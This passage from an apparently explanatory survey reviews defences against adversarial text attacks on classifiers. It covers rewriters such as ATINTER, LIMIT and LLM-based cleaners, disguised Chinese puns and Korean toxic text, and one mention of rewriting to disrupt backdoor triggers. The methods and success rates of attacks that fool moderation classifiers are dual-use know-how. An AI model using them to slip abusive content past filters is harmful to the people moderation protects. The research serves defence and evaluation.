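The system corrected more than 60% of inserted characters in the real posts, but fewer than 20% of homophones in one collection and fewer than 30% in the other. It still got some insertions wrong. In one example, an attack turned 垃圾 ("rubbish") into 垃圾极 and 没有 ("there is no") into 没t有. The translation removed the "t", but it deleted 圾 from the other word instead of the added 极. The result, 垃极, isn't a word, but the classifier returned to the correct label.

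With at most one altered word per post, translation alone raised a classifier's accuracy on the real abusive posts from 48.8% to 85.7%, and adding the sound and shape features raised it to 92.3%. Translation lowered accuracy on ordinary posts only from 88% to 87%. Of 1,000 altered texts that had fooled the undefended classifier, 21.9% still fooled it after translation. The defence was weaker against an attacker who could query the classifier and the translator together, with 37.5% of attacks succeeding, compared with 86.0% without a defence.

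### ATINTER: learning to undo each step

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, applied the same idea to English with T5, a language model that turns one text into another. Their system, ATINTER, learns from the intermediate stages of an attack as well as its final result. If an attack changes the original x into x₁, then x₂ and so on up to xₖ, the rewriter T should satisfy

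T(xᵢ) = x for every i from 1 to k, and T(x) = x

In the film review from the first section, both "A warm, laughable, engaging film" and "A warm, laughable, charter film" should become "A warm, funny, engaging film". The second condition teaches the model to copy unaltered text, which is its only protection against over-correction.

Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER only on TextFooler's synonym substitutions. They let each attack query the defended BERT classifier without a query limit. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed. DeepWordBug changes letters instead of whole words.

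| Attack | SST-2, no defence | SST-2, ATINTER | AG News, no defence | AG News, ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 73.0 |
| PWWS | 13.4 | 22.9 | 43.2 | 63.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6 | 25.3 | 38.9 | 49.7 |
| BAE | 33.9 | 34.2 | 84.8 | 87.3 |

Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than half a point on both collections. ATINTER hardly helped against BAE on SST-2, perhaps because BAE, unlike TextFooler, uses a language model to choose its substitutes.

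Larger rewriters did better. On SST-2, with a fifth attack included, an average of 20.4% of attacks failed without a defence. A T5 model with 60 million parameters raised this only to 21.9%, the standard model with 220 million to 29.4%, and one with 3 billion to 45.9%. The training also partly carries over to other subjects. A rewriter trained on film reviews raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks on AG News from 18.2% to 30.8%, compared with 73.0% for one trained on news.

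ATINTER is trained to reproduce the original text exactly, but Gupta and colleagues measured only the classifier's predictions. Their results don't show how often ATINTER restored the original words.

### LIMIT: training on its own wrong outputs

During training, TextShield (2020) predicted each character from the correct characters before it. In use, a model predicts from its own output, so after one mistake its input differs from what it was trained on. This problem is called exposure bias. *Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly for any mismatch between training data and real text. Its system, LIMIT, tries to reduce that mismatch by learning from its own errors.

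LIMIT starts from a Chinese T5 model and 300,000 texts from Wikipedia, in which a program alters about 15% of the characters. Training then works as follows:

1. For each altered text, the model generates 12 likely corrections. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step, with an adjustment that makes the results more varied.
2. LIMIT ranks these outputs by how similar they are to the original, partly with BLEU, a score based on shared words and short phrases.
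3. A ranking loss teaches the model to place the altered text x closer to a better output a than to a worse output b.

A standard ranking loss of this kind is

max(0, γ + sim(x, b) − sim(x, a))

where sim is the similarity between the model's representations of two texts and γ is a margin, which Feng and colleagues set to 0.01. A second loss, of the same form as RoCBert's, pulls each altered text towards its original.

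### A reward for similarity to the input

To limit over-correction, LIMIT also changes how the model chooses its output. It looks for the sentence y with the highest value of

Σₜ [log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, x) + α × sim(yₜ, x)]

The first term is the model's usual log probability for the next token. The second is higher for tokens whose meaning is closer to that of the received text. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and similarities of 0.2 and 0.9. With α at 0.5, the best value in the tests, their scores are −0.59 and −0.47, so the less probable token scores higher.

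The reward can change which of two tokens is chosen only when their probabilities are already fairly close. LIMIT uses cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, so at α = 0.5 the reward can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Apart from what the model learned in training, LIMIT has no equivalent of Simple-CSC's heavy penalty for unrelated characters.

### Results by type of change

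Feng and colleagues tested LIMIT on the PROTECT test sets, named after the group's earlier correction system. Each set contains 1,000 sentences, about half of them altered. The first three sets each focus on one kind of disguise, the fourth mixes them, and the fifth adds insertions, deletions, swapped characters and look-alikes from other scripts. The table below gives F1 in per cent.

| Type of change | BERT | ATINTER | PROTECT | LIMIT | GPT-3.5 |
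|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pinyin | 33.0 | 61.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 22.1 |
| Abbreviated pinyin | 43.0 | 35.6 | 57.7 | 63.5 | 3.4 |
| Split characters | 54.4 | 78.7 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 28.3 | 41.3 | 71.2 | 81.2 | 19.4 |
| Mixed, with insertions and deletions | 15.8 | 23.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 11.0 |

LIMIT did best on every set, but its lead over PROTECT was small on full pinyin and split characters. On abbreviated pinyin, LIMIT restored more of the original text, but a larger share of its changes were wrong. Its recall, calculated from the F1 scores, was about 58%, against 44% for PROTECT, and its precision was 69.8%, against 84.8%.

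GPT-3.5 had ten examples in its prompt and no special training. Its scores are years out of date, and newer models approach the task differently. For example, *Phun-Bench* shows the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model. Both models convert a homophone to pinyin before looking for the original word.

Learning from mistakes seems to account for little of LIMIT's success at restoration, despite the paper's title. On the mixed set, ordinary training gave an F1 of 75.2%, adding the model's own wrong outputs raised it to 75.6%, and adding the similarity reward raised it to 81.2%. In another comparison that kept the reward, replacing the ranking loss with a more common one lowered F1 from 81.2% to 79.3%.

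The paper also reports larger gains from learning from mistakes on other tasks, such as 3.1 points on IFLYTEK, a collection of long texts. But the starting accuracy in that comparison, 56.2%, is what BERT scored on the altered texts without any defence. The starting accuracy on CMNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, also matches BERT's score without a defence. Those gains may therefore measure the benefit of having a corrector at all.

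### Over-correction and under-correction

Feng and colleagues also counted over-corrections and under-corrections, which are errors left in place. "Ordinary training" means a model without LIMIT's additions.

| Type of change | Ordinary training, over / under | PROTECT, over / under | LIMIT, over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pinyin | 151 / 636 | 92 / 423 | 43 / 149 |
| Abbreviated pinyin | 107 / 428 | 22 / 319 | 31 / 310 |
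| Split characters | 131 / 286 | 26 / 72 | 24 / 67 |
| Mixed | 124 / 522 | 48 / 310 | 33 / 134 |

These figures can't all be numbers of sentences, though the paper describes them that way. The model with ordinary training has 636 under-corrections on full pinyin, but only 499 sentences in that set were altered. The figures may count individual errors, so it isn't safe to convert them into a percentage of sentences.

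They still allow comparisons within a row. On full pinyin, LIMIT made less than a third as many over-corrections as ordinary training and less than a quarter as many under-corrections. Abbreviated pinyin is the exception, where LIMIT made slightly fewer under-corrections than PROTECT but more over-corrections. In all four sets, LIMIT left errors in place roughly 3 to 10 times as often as it damaged correct text.

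### Small gains for Chinese classifiers

The researchers then put LIMIT in front of BERT classifiers and altered the test texts with the same kinds of change. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Collection | Unaltered | Altered, no defence | Altered, LIMIT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS (news headlines) | 66.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 0.6 |
| AFQMC (pairs of questions) | 75.1 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 0.0 |
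| CMNLI (pairs of sentences) | 80.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 1.6 |
| IFLYTEK (long texts) | 58.4 | 56.2 | 59.7 | 3.5 |
| COLDataset (offensive posts) | 93.1 | 80.5 | 82.4 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives gains of 1.9 points for AFQMC, 3.1 for CMNLI and 2.5 for IFLYTEK, which don't match its own table.)

The gains were small partly because the changes did little harm. The program altered characters at random instead of searching for changes that would fool the classifier, and accuracy fell by more than 4 points only on COLDataset. LIMIT recovered only 1.9 of the 12.6 points lost there. On IFLYTEK, accuracy was higher after correction than on the unaltered texts, so undoing the damage can't explain the whole gain there.

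The paper also reports identical accuracy on unaltered text with and without LIMIT for all five collections. Perhaps none of LIMIT's over-corrections affected these scores, or perhaps the researchers didn't run it on unaltered text. In the second case, the table doesn't measure how much false alarms lower accuracy.

An English version of LIMIT did far better on AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered by 14 attack methods. BERT's accuracy on the collection's film reviews was 66.2% with LIMIT and 32.3% without it. But the scores without LIMIT came from earlier papers, so the two classifiers may have differed in other ways.

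LIMIT also helped a program that writes titles for Chinese scientific abstracts, a task where wording matters more than a label. ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference title appears in the output in the same order, was 61.4 for unaltered abstracts. For altered abstracts, it was 55.5 with LIMIT and 46.1 with ATINTER.

### Asking a language model to clean the text

Large language models can rewrite a suspicious text from instructions alone, without training on altered examples. Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, told a model to leave ordinary text unchanged and to repair attacked text with as few character changes as possible. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, this reduced the success rate of an attack on SST-2 from 56.0% to 23.8%.

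The instructions did not cover some simple changes. For example, an attack added a sad face made of punctuation to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", and the rewriter left it there. After Lin and colleagues described this kind of change in the prompt, the rewriter removed the face. Accuracy on texts with such additions rose from 89.1% to 97.7%.

In a harder case, an attack turned "it's a charming and often affecting journey" into "it's not a charming and often affecting journey" and added a meaningless user name. The rewriter removed the name but kept "not". Lin and colleagues count this as a failure because the review's recorded label is positive. But the attack had changed the sentence's meaning, and nothing in the text shows that "not" was added. A rewriter that deleted it would also reverse the meaning of honest negative reviews.

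### When "hate" becomes "love"

*ExplainableGuard* made such a reversal. It prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner, a language model that works through a problem before answering, to check a text's characters, words, structure and meaning in turn. The model then labels the text as attacked or not, writes a clean version and explains its changes.

In the example, an IMDb review calls a film "really sad, and touching", says the unbelievable ending "kind of ruined it", and ends with "But, except for that, I hate the movie." The model flagged "hate" as altered because it contradicted the rest of the review, and replaced it with "love".

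The paper doesn't print the original review, but "love" probably restores its meaning. After a complaint about the ending, "except for that" should introduce praise, so "hate" makes little sense. The paper also lists the case among its successful defences, which implies the review's recorded label was positive. The exact word is less certain, since "loved", "like" or "enjoyed" would fit as well.

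The reasoning behind the change is less reliable than the result. Some reviewers praise a film's acting and music and then say they hated the film. A rewriter that treats such a contradiction as evidence of an attack will replace the writer's opinion with the opposite one. A pool based on spelling, sound or synonyms would rarely allow this, because "hate" and "love" don't look or sound alike and aren't synonyms. *ExplainableGuard* reports no test on unaltered text, so there is no measure of how often the system makes this mistake.

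Its other examples show smaller problems. The model correctly deleted "unfortunately" from the end of a favourable review, which word-for-word replacement can't do, but it also capitalised names that were in lower case. In a question about a "long term gaol for 2017", it correctly changed "gaol" to "goal" but explained that the two words were homophones, although "gaol" is pronounced like "jail".

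Explanations can also make people trust a repair more than they should. Two annotators rated 40 successful defences, and for 72.5% of them at least one annotator would have trusted the system on similar texts. When the model explained its changes without the step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 42.5%. But the annotators saw the attacked text, the repaired text and the explanation without the original, so they could judge whether a repair sounded reasonable but not whether it was correct.

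The defence was fairly weak. Under the same type of attack on SST-2, it reduced the success rate from 56.0% to 40.9%, while the rate with Lin and colleagues' simpler instructions was 23.8%.

### Rewording on purpose

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, had GPT-4o paraphrase, summarise and back-translate each text instead of trying to restore its original wording. They ran the classifier on all three versions and took the majority label. They told GPT-4o to paraphrase in a neutral tone without distinctive style, so even a perfect paraphrase of an unaltered text would change the writer's words.

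These are the accuracies in per cent for BERT on SST-2:

| Texts | No defence | ATINTER | Three GPT-4o versions | Three GPT-2 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.7 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 88.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 15.5 | 26.4 | 89.5 | 85.9 |
| PWWS | 12.3 | 24.9 | 82.0 | 76.5 |
| TextFooler | 4.7 | 24.2 | 79.1 | 74.0 |

The last column shows that the method doesn't need a large model once it has examples to learn from. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 10,000 sentences and used the results to train GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-2 can run locally, so private texts don't have to be sent to an outside service.

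Jiang and colleagues ran the attacks in this comparison before adding the defence, so the attacker couldn't adapt to it. Their test should therefore have been easier for ATINTER than its own, where the attacker could query the defended system. Surprisingly, ATINTER's result under TextFooler was almost the same in both, at 24.2% in their test and 24.0% in its own.

The same rewriting also disrupts backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. When the trigger was a rare word, rewriting reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 12.3%. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) applies this idea to training data, rewriting it before a model is trained on it. It gives the rewriter examples of safe text to follow, because the rewriter would otherwise have only its own knowledge to distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

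### Putting limits back

Recent work on Chinese correction aims to make generative models more restrained. In *CSRP*, Tian, Zhou and Lan (2026) attribute systematic over-correction to the usual training method, which raises the probability of the reference answer without directly rewarding precision. They added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out corrections and receives a higher reward for efficient edits. This improved the main score by a relative 8%. Precision on a Chinese grammar correction test reached 57.2%, the best result at the time, but more than two in five edits were still counted as wrong. *CEC-Zero* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning and, like LIMIT, trains a model on its own mistakes. It raised F1 by 5 to 8 points over strong fine-tuned language models on nine spelling tests. Both systems address ordinary errors, so their results may not carry over to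 deliberately disguised words.

Instructions can also limit the rewrite. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), which tests how well language models moderate disguised Chinese, has the model copy out the visible text before interpreting it. The model may then recover only what the text and its context support, and must stay close to the visible text if it remains unsure. A moderator can compare the literal copy with the proposed original.

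A defence could also check the model's rewrite by lining it up with the received text and testing each difference separately. It could accept 蕉绿 → 焦虑 because the two words sound the same, and "gaol" → "goal" because two letters have changed places. It would leave "hate" → "love" for a person to decide, even though that repair was probably right.

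## How sound, shape and script affect what can be recovered

Some disguised words have more than one plausible original, and the number can depend on the sentence. In 他是我们的jl ("he is our jl"), the abbreviated pinyin "jl" can only mean 经理 ("manager"), but in 请把jl发给我 ("please send me the jl"), it could mean 简历 ("CV") or 记录 ("record"). If writers mean the CV in 60% of such messages and the record in the rest, even the best language model can be right only 60% of the time.

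In general, no defence can restore a form x in a given context more often, on average, than

max P(c | x, context)

which is the probability of the likeliest original c. The limit is high when few words fit the form, or when the context rules out most of them. Real systems can fall well below it, because they may not know the sounds and shapes that link a form to its original, or may know them and fail to use them. Comparing machines with people helps to separate these causes. If people can restore a text, it contains enough information, so ambiguity can't explain a machine's failure on it.

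### Known puns and new spellings

Ma and colleagues tested how far language models can restore Chinese puns they may already have met in training. Three native speakers picked 365 common homophones from posts written between 2010 and 2025 on two Chinese platforms, Weibo and Tieba, and recorded the original of each. A program then respelt every homophone in four new ways. The resulting dataset, HomoP-CN, includes 鸭梨 (ya1 li2, a kind of pear), the pun on 压力 (ya1 li4, "pressure"):

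| Variant | Characters replaced | Tones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some | Same | 鸭黎 (ya1 li2) |
| 2 | All | Same | 鸦黎 (ya1 li2) |
| 3 | Some | Changed | 鸭莉 (ya1 li4) |
| 4 | All | Changed | 讶利 (ya4 li4) |

The models received each form without a surrounding sentence and had to give the original word. The table shows the percentage of exact answers. Llama and Qwen are small models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are larger models from early 2025 that reason before answering.

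| Model | Known pun | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Variant average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 6.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.2 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 38.6 | 34.5 | 37.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 | 37.0 | 51.4 |

Variants 1 and 2 sound exactly like the known pun, so a reader who worked purely from sound would find them as easy as the pun. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83.3% on the pun to 63.6% on variant 1 and 51.5% on variant 2, which means that much of its success depended on familiar characters. For every model except Llama, replacing all the characters with exact homophones (variant 2) did more harm than replacing some of them and changing the tone (variant 3). A changed tone can even help. The pun 鸭梨 differs in tone from 压力 ("pressure"), but 鸭莉 sounds exactly like it.

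The variant scores probably understate what the models could do with real text. Without a surrounding sentence, a respelling may fit several words, but only one counts as correct. Ma and colleagues didn't ask people to restore the same variants, so it isn't clear how many of the errors come from ambiguity.

### The consistency ratio

To separate memory from reasoning, Ma and colleagues took the puns that a model had restored and counted how many of their variants it also restored. If D is the set of restored puns, the consistency ratio is

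CR = (1 / |D|) × Σ (restored variants of X) / 4

where the sum runs over every pun X in D. Suppose a model restores 蕉绿 ("banana-green") to 焦虑 ("anxiety") and does the same for 蕉律 and 浇律, but turns 绞绿 into 交律 and 搅侣 into 交友. It has restored two of the four variants, so this pun contributes 0.5. A ratio near 1 suggests that the model works from sound, and a ratio near 0 suggests that it has memorised pairs of puns and originals.

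Each ratio can be no higher than the variant average divided by the score on known puns, and it reaches that limit only if every restored variant belongs to a restored pun. From the accuracy table, the limits are 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.60 for o3-mini, 0.42 for Llama and 0.30 for Qwen. DeepSeek-R1 therefore failed on at least 38% of the variants of puns it could restore. Llama's ratio means little because it restored only 19 puns.

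A low ratio doesn't prove memorisation, however, because variants 3 and 4 can also sound less like the original, which would make them harder even for a model that reasons well. Ma and colleagues expected models to rely more on memory when the original word was common, but found little connection. The difference in sound between the pun and the original mattered more, especially for o3-mini.

### Tone, meaning and missing syllables

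Ma and colleagues also grouped the puns by which parts of the original's sound they kept. The small models did best when both the syllables and the tones matched, but the large ones did not. The researchers conclude that a matching tone helps large models more than a matching syllable does. If so, large models should restore 灰常 (hui1 chang2) to 非常 (fei1 chang2, "very") more easily than 鸭梨 to 压力. But each group contains different words, so some of the effect may come from how well known the puns are.

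All four models did worse on puns when the disguised form was itself an existing word. The prompt identified the input as a homophone, so the models didn't have to detect the disguise. The word's ordinary meaning seems to have interfered with finding the intended one.

Real reviews show a similar pattern. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on identifying the kinds of disguise in each review. The model's F1 was 59% for homophones that aren't words, such as 灰常 ("grey often"), and 47% for those that are, such as 炒鸡 (chao3 ji1, "fried chicken") for 超级 (chao1 ji2, "super"). These scores measure whether the model recognised the type of disguise, not whether it recovered the original. On the easier task of detecting whether a review contained any disguise, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash had F1 scores between 74% and 78%.

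Shortened forms were the hardest to restore. Young people write 酱紫 (jiang4 zi3, "sauce purple") for 这样子 (zhe4 yang4 zi5, "like this"), because the first two syllables merge in rapid speech. Llama and Qwen restored none of the puns that had fewer characters than the original, and the larger models also did worst on these. In another example, from the review study, 报吃 (bao4 chi1, "newspaper eat") stands for 不好吃 (bu4 hao3 chi1, "not tasty"), with 不好 merged into one syllable. Abbreviated pinyin, which was also LIMIT's weak point, loses even more of each syllable.

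### What a sentence adds

DeepSeek-V3 wrote a simple sentence around each original word, the researchers swapped in the pun, and three native speakers checked the result. One sentence is 鸭梨好大，我想去散步放松一下 ("The pear is so big, I want to take a walk and relax"). The table shows the percentage of puns restored with the sentence and then with further help.

| Model | Pun alone | With sentence | Sentence and pinyin | Sentence and step-by-step instruction | Sentence and examples | Sentence and worked reasoning |
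|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 5.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6 | 29.3 | 26.9 | 27.7 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| o3-mini | 62.2 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 91.0 |

The sentence helped every model, but not on every pun. With the sentence, DeepSeek-R1 restored 40 more puns but lost 17 that it had restored without it. o3-mini restored 62 more and lost 25.

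Telling a model to reason step by step could also produce a wrong answer. Given 非珠牛 (fei1 zhu1 niu2) in a sentence about music, one model split it into 非珠 and 牛, matched the first part to 非洲 ("Africa") and answered 非洲鼓 ("African drum"). The original was 非主流 (fei1 zhu3 liu2, "non-mainstream"). When the prompt included worked examples comparing the pinyin of puns and originals, the answer was correct, and the explanation included the fact that some speakers confuse n and l.

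Ma and colleagues checked their results on 100 real Weibo sentences, ten for each of ten puns. With worked reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 restored 99% of them, o3-mini 93%, Qwen 64% and Llama 12%. On the artificial sentences for the same ten puns, Qwen had restored 80% and Llama 30%, so real text was harder for the small models. The ten puns also seem to have been easier than average, since DeepSeek-R1 restored all of them in the artificial sentences.

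### Why pinyin in the prompt did not help

Adding the pinyin of the sentence and the pun did not change the scores of DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, because each model gained as many correct answers as it lost (15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 23 for o3-mini). Some of these gains and losses may be ordinary variation between runs. Both small models did slightly worse with the pinyin.

One likely reason is that capable models already know the pinyin. *Phun-Bench* divides the restoration of its respelt idioms into two steps, from characters to pinyin and from pinyin to the idiom, and compares them with doing the task directly. These are the percentages of correct answers:

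| Model | Characters to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom | Characters to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 95.6 | 82.6 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 94.6 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.7 |

If errors in the two steps were independent, Qwen3-8B would restore about 79% of the idioms (0.956 × 0.826) by way of pinyin, five times as many as it restored directly. DeepSeek-R1 already writes out the pinyin in its reasoning, so providing it would help little.

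That doesn't explain why the small models in Ma and colleagues' test gained nothing. Three differences between the tests may matter:

- In *Phun-Bench*'s second step, the pinyin replaces the misleading characters. In the HomoP-CN prompt, it appears beside them.
- *Phun-Bench* uses exact homophones, so the pinyin of the respelling is also that of the original. Many internet puns are only near-homophones. The pinyin of 鸭梨 has the wrong tone, and that of 酱紫 lacks a syllable.
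- An idiom has four syllables, which leaves very few possibilities. Even ignoring tones, about 400 syllables can form some 26 billion sequences of four, while *Phun-Bench* drew its originals from a list of 2,857 idioms. Two syllables can form only 160,000 sequences, so many more ordinary words share a pronunciation.

Neither study tested these explanations separately, but they suggest that a defence should use pinyin to look up candidates rather than just add it to the prompt.

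### What newer models know about Chinese sounds

A model can be better than people at giving the pronunciation of characters but worse at using it to restore text. In *Phun-Bench*, three Chinese students gave the right pinyin for 98% of common characters, 72% of less common ones and 46% of rare ones, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 100%, 99.8% and 82.2%. Yet DeepSeek-V3 restored only two thirds of the respelt idioms. The students restored nearly all of the ones they saw, so the idioms were recoverable.

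Reasoning closes most of this gap. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, restored 37% of the idioms when it answered immediately and 98% when it reasoned first. The smallest, with 0.6 billion, restored none with or without reasoning.

Puns in sentences remained harder to restore. *Phun-Bench* includes 1,684 of them, such as 朱圆章 ("vermilion round seal"), a pun on the name of the emperor 朱元璋. DeepSeek-R1 located the pun in 99.0% of the sentences but recovered the original in only 81.3%.

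Models handle tone particularly poorly. Qwen3-8B had to restore 案怖臼颁, a respelling of 按部就班 ("step by step"). It correctly wrote the syllables as *an bu jiu ban*, but left out the tones. It then answered 安步就班, which isn't the idiom, and made up a meaning for it. Checking the tone would have ruled out this answer, because 案 and 按 both have the fourth tone, while 安 has the first.

Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, measured this weakness more directly. Each item in their test, PinyinBench, pairs a true statement that two characters sound the same with a false one. For 包 (bao1), the true statement might name 胞 (bao1) and the false one 抱 (bao4). DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that answered without reasoning first, picked the true statement 92.3% of the time when only the opening consonant differed and 90.7% when only the rest of the syllable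 did. When only the tone differed, it scored 72.7%, against 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5 models without instruction training scored between 51% and 56% on tone, even with 32 billion parameters.

Ji and colleagues trained simple classifiers that could reliably read a character's tone from the numbers inside the models. But altering those numbers to indicate a different tone changed the models' output much less than making the same kind of change for consonants and vowels, so the models seem to store tone without making much use of it. Errors were also more frequent when the wrong pair of characters was more common than the right one.

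One test in *Phun-Bench* seems to contradict this, but a model could pass it while ignoring tones. The model has to choose which of four words sounds most like a given word. When the right answer differed only in tone, the largest Qwen3 model, with reasoning, chose correctly 99% of the time. A model that ignored tones would also choose correctly, because the right answer would sound identical to the given word. It would fail PinyinBench, where the same difference makes a statement false.

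### Korean letters and syllable blocks

Korean writing shows pronunciation far more directly. Its alphabet, Hangul, groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. The block 김 (*kim*) consists of ㄱ (k), ㅣ (i) and ㅁ (m). Every block has an initial consonant (sometimes silent) and a vowel, and many also have a final consonant.

A writer can change one letter in a Korean syllable block and leave the rest intact. *PHISH in MESH* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides sets of letters that sound similar in each position. For 김, the sets contain three initial consonants, two vowels and two final consonants, including the original letters. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible blocks, compared with dozens of characters for a Chinese syllable such as *jiao*. A word of three such blocks has 1,728 possible spellings, but few of them will be real words.

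Sound doesn't always determine the spelling, however. Several Korean consonants sound the same at the end of a syllable, so 낫 ("sickle"), 낮 ("daytime") and 낯 ("face") are homophones on their own. A defence given only the sound would need context to choose among them, as in Chinese.

### KOTOX: five classes of disguise

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, studied disguised reviews on travel and map sites and turned the writers' habits into rules. (This is a different Lee from the one behind BitAbuse.) They sorted the rules into five classes:

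| Class | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 여러분 ("fellow Koreans") | 헌쿡인 열어분 |
| Shape | 멍멍이 귀엽다 ("the doggy is cute") | 댕댕이 커엽다 |
| Other scripts and languages | 공부 망했어요 ("my studying went badly") | Gongbu mang했어요 |
| Order and spacing | 오랜만에 외국여행 ("a trip abroad after a long time") | 오만랜에 외여국행 |
| Added symbols | Any text | The same text with hearts, brackets or emoticons |

The disguises preserve different clues to the original word. In 열어분, the letter ㄹ has moved from the start of the second block to the end of the first, which hardly affects the pronunciation. 댕댕이 sounds different from the original word, but 댕 looks like 멍. Some writers turn words upside down, so that 눈물 ("tears") becomes 롬곡.

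The KOTOX dataset starts from 2,294 pairs of offensive and neutral sentences. A program disguised each pair three times, using two, three or four classes of change at once. A language model helped with some of the changes between scripts and languages.

These disguises lowered the F1 of XLM-R, a multilingual classifier trained on plain text, from 95.06% on plain sentences to 53.66% on disguised ones. Training it on disguised text instead raised its F1 to 89.57% on disguised sentences and 96.30% on plain ones. The same rules produced the disguised training and test sentences, so this improvement doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new kind of disguise.

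Lee and colleagues also compared error rates by class of disguise, using HateBERT, a classifier originally trained on English. It misclassified 27% of sentences with sound changes, 29% with changes of shape or script, 35% with changes of order or spacing and 36% with added symbols. Every sentence contained at least two classes of disguise, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one class. They also measure classification rather than restoration. Added symbols may cause many classification errors and still be among the easiest changes to undo, because the original word remains in the text.

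### Restoring Korean sentences

Lee and colleagues tested restoration only on the neutral sentences, using two scores. BERTScore compares meanings through a language model's embeddings, while chrF measures how many short runs of characters the output shares with the original. A Hangul block normally counts as one character, so one wrong letter makes the whole block wrong.

| Restored by | BERTScore | chrF |
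|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 66.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on KOTOX | 77.9 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 83.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4.1, five examples | 87.2 | 52.6 |
| Three Korean speakers, average | 95.6 | 82.1 |

The Korean speakers worked on 500 of the test sentences. They recovered most of the original wording, so ambiguity accounts for only a small part of the models' errors. But the speakers didn't score 100 either, perhaps because a disguised sentence can leave the original spacing and spelling unclear. GPT-4.1 is an older model with no special training on disguised Korean, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

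Real disguises were harder to undo than artificial ones. On 144 reviews from sites such as Agoda and Google Maps, the trained Qwen model's chrF fell from 36.3 to 22.0. Two Korean-focused models, EXAONE and Bllossom, fell from 34.4 to 29.4 and from 40.0 to 30.6, but their BERTScores rose from about 78 to about 90 on the same reviews. The models probably did not preserve meaning better while moving further from the original wording, so the BERTScores for the two collections may not be comparable.

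### MESH: giving the classifier the sound

Kim and colleagues left the disguised text as it was and gave their classifier its pronunciation as a second input. They tested this defence, MESH, against PHISH, a program that replaces letters with similar-sounding ones. MESH works in three steps:

1. A pronunciation program converts the text into a sequence of sounds. For 할아버지 ("grandfather") and the disguised form 하라버지, it should produce the same sequence.
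2. The classifier computes an embedding for each token of the text and for each sound.
3. In every layer, each text token draws information from the sounds, with more weight on those that seem relevant. One version does this after the usual exchange of information among text tokens, and the other does it instead of that exchange.

The classifiers were trained only on unaltered comments, so they couldn't memorise PHISH's changes. The table shows F1 on KoLD, a collection of Korean comments. In the altered comments, PHISH changed up to two letters per syllable in 30% of the syllables that allowed a change. KCBERT is a BERT model trained on online comments.

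| Classifier | Unaltered | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.1 | 56.6 | 18.5 |
| BERT, sound instead of text exchange | 75.9 | 68.9 | 7.0 |
| BERT, sound after text exchange | 79.5 | 70.9 | 8.6 |
| KCBERT | 77.5 | 69.2 | 8.3 |
| KCBERT, sound instead of text exchange | 77.7 | 72.4 | 5.3 |
| KCBERT, sound after text exchange | 81.4 | 72.7 | 8.7 |

Pronunciation made a large difference for BERT. PHISH often creates blocks that are missing from BERT's vocabulary, which BERT replaces with a token for an unknown word. The pronunciation can restore some of the lost information. On K-HATERS, another collection of comments, unknown tokens became about 45 times as common for BERT when PHISH changed one letter in each of 30% of the syllables. They became only about nine times as common for KCBERT, which had learned many unusual spellings in training.

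KCBERT's results are less clear. Adding the sound after the text exchange raised its F1 by 3.5 points on altered comments and 3.9 on unaltered ones, so the classifier was better overall but no more resistant to the disguise. Kim and colleagues take the gain on unaltered comments as a sign that real comments already contain disguises based on sound. That is possible, but this version's additional layers might also have helped without any information about sound.

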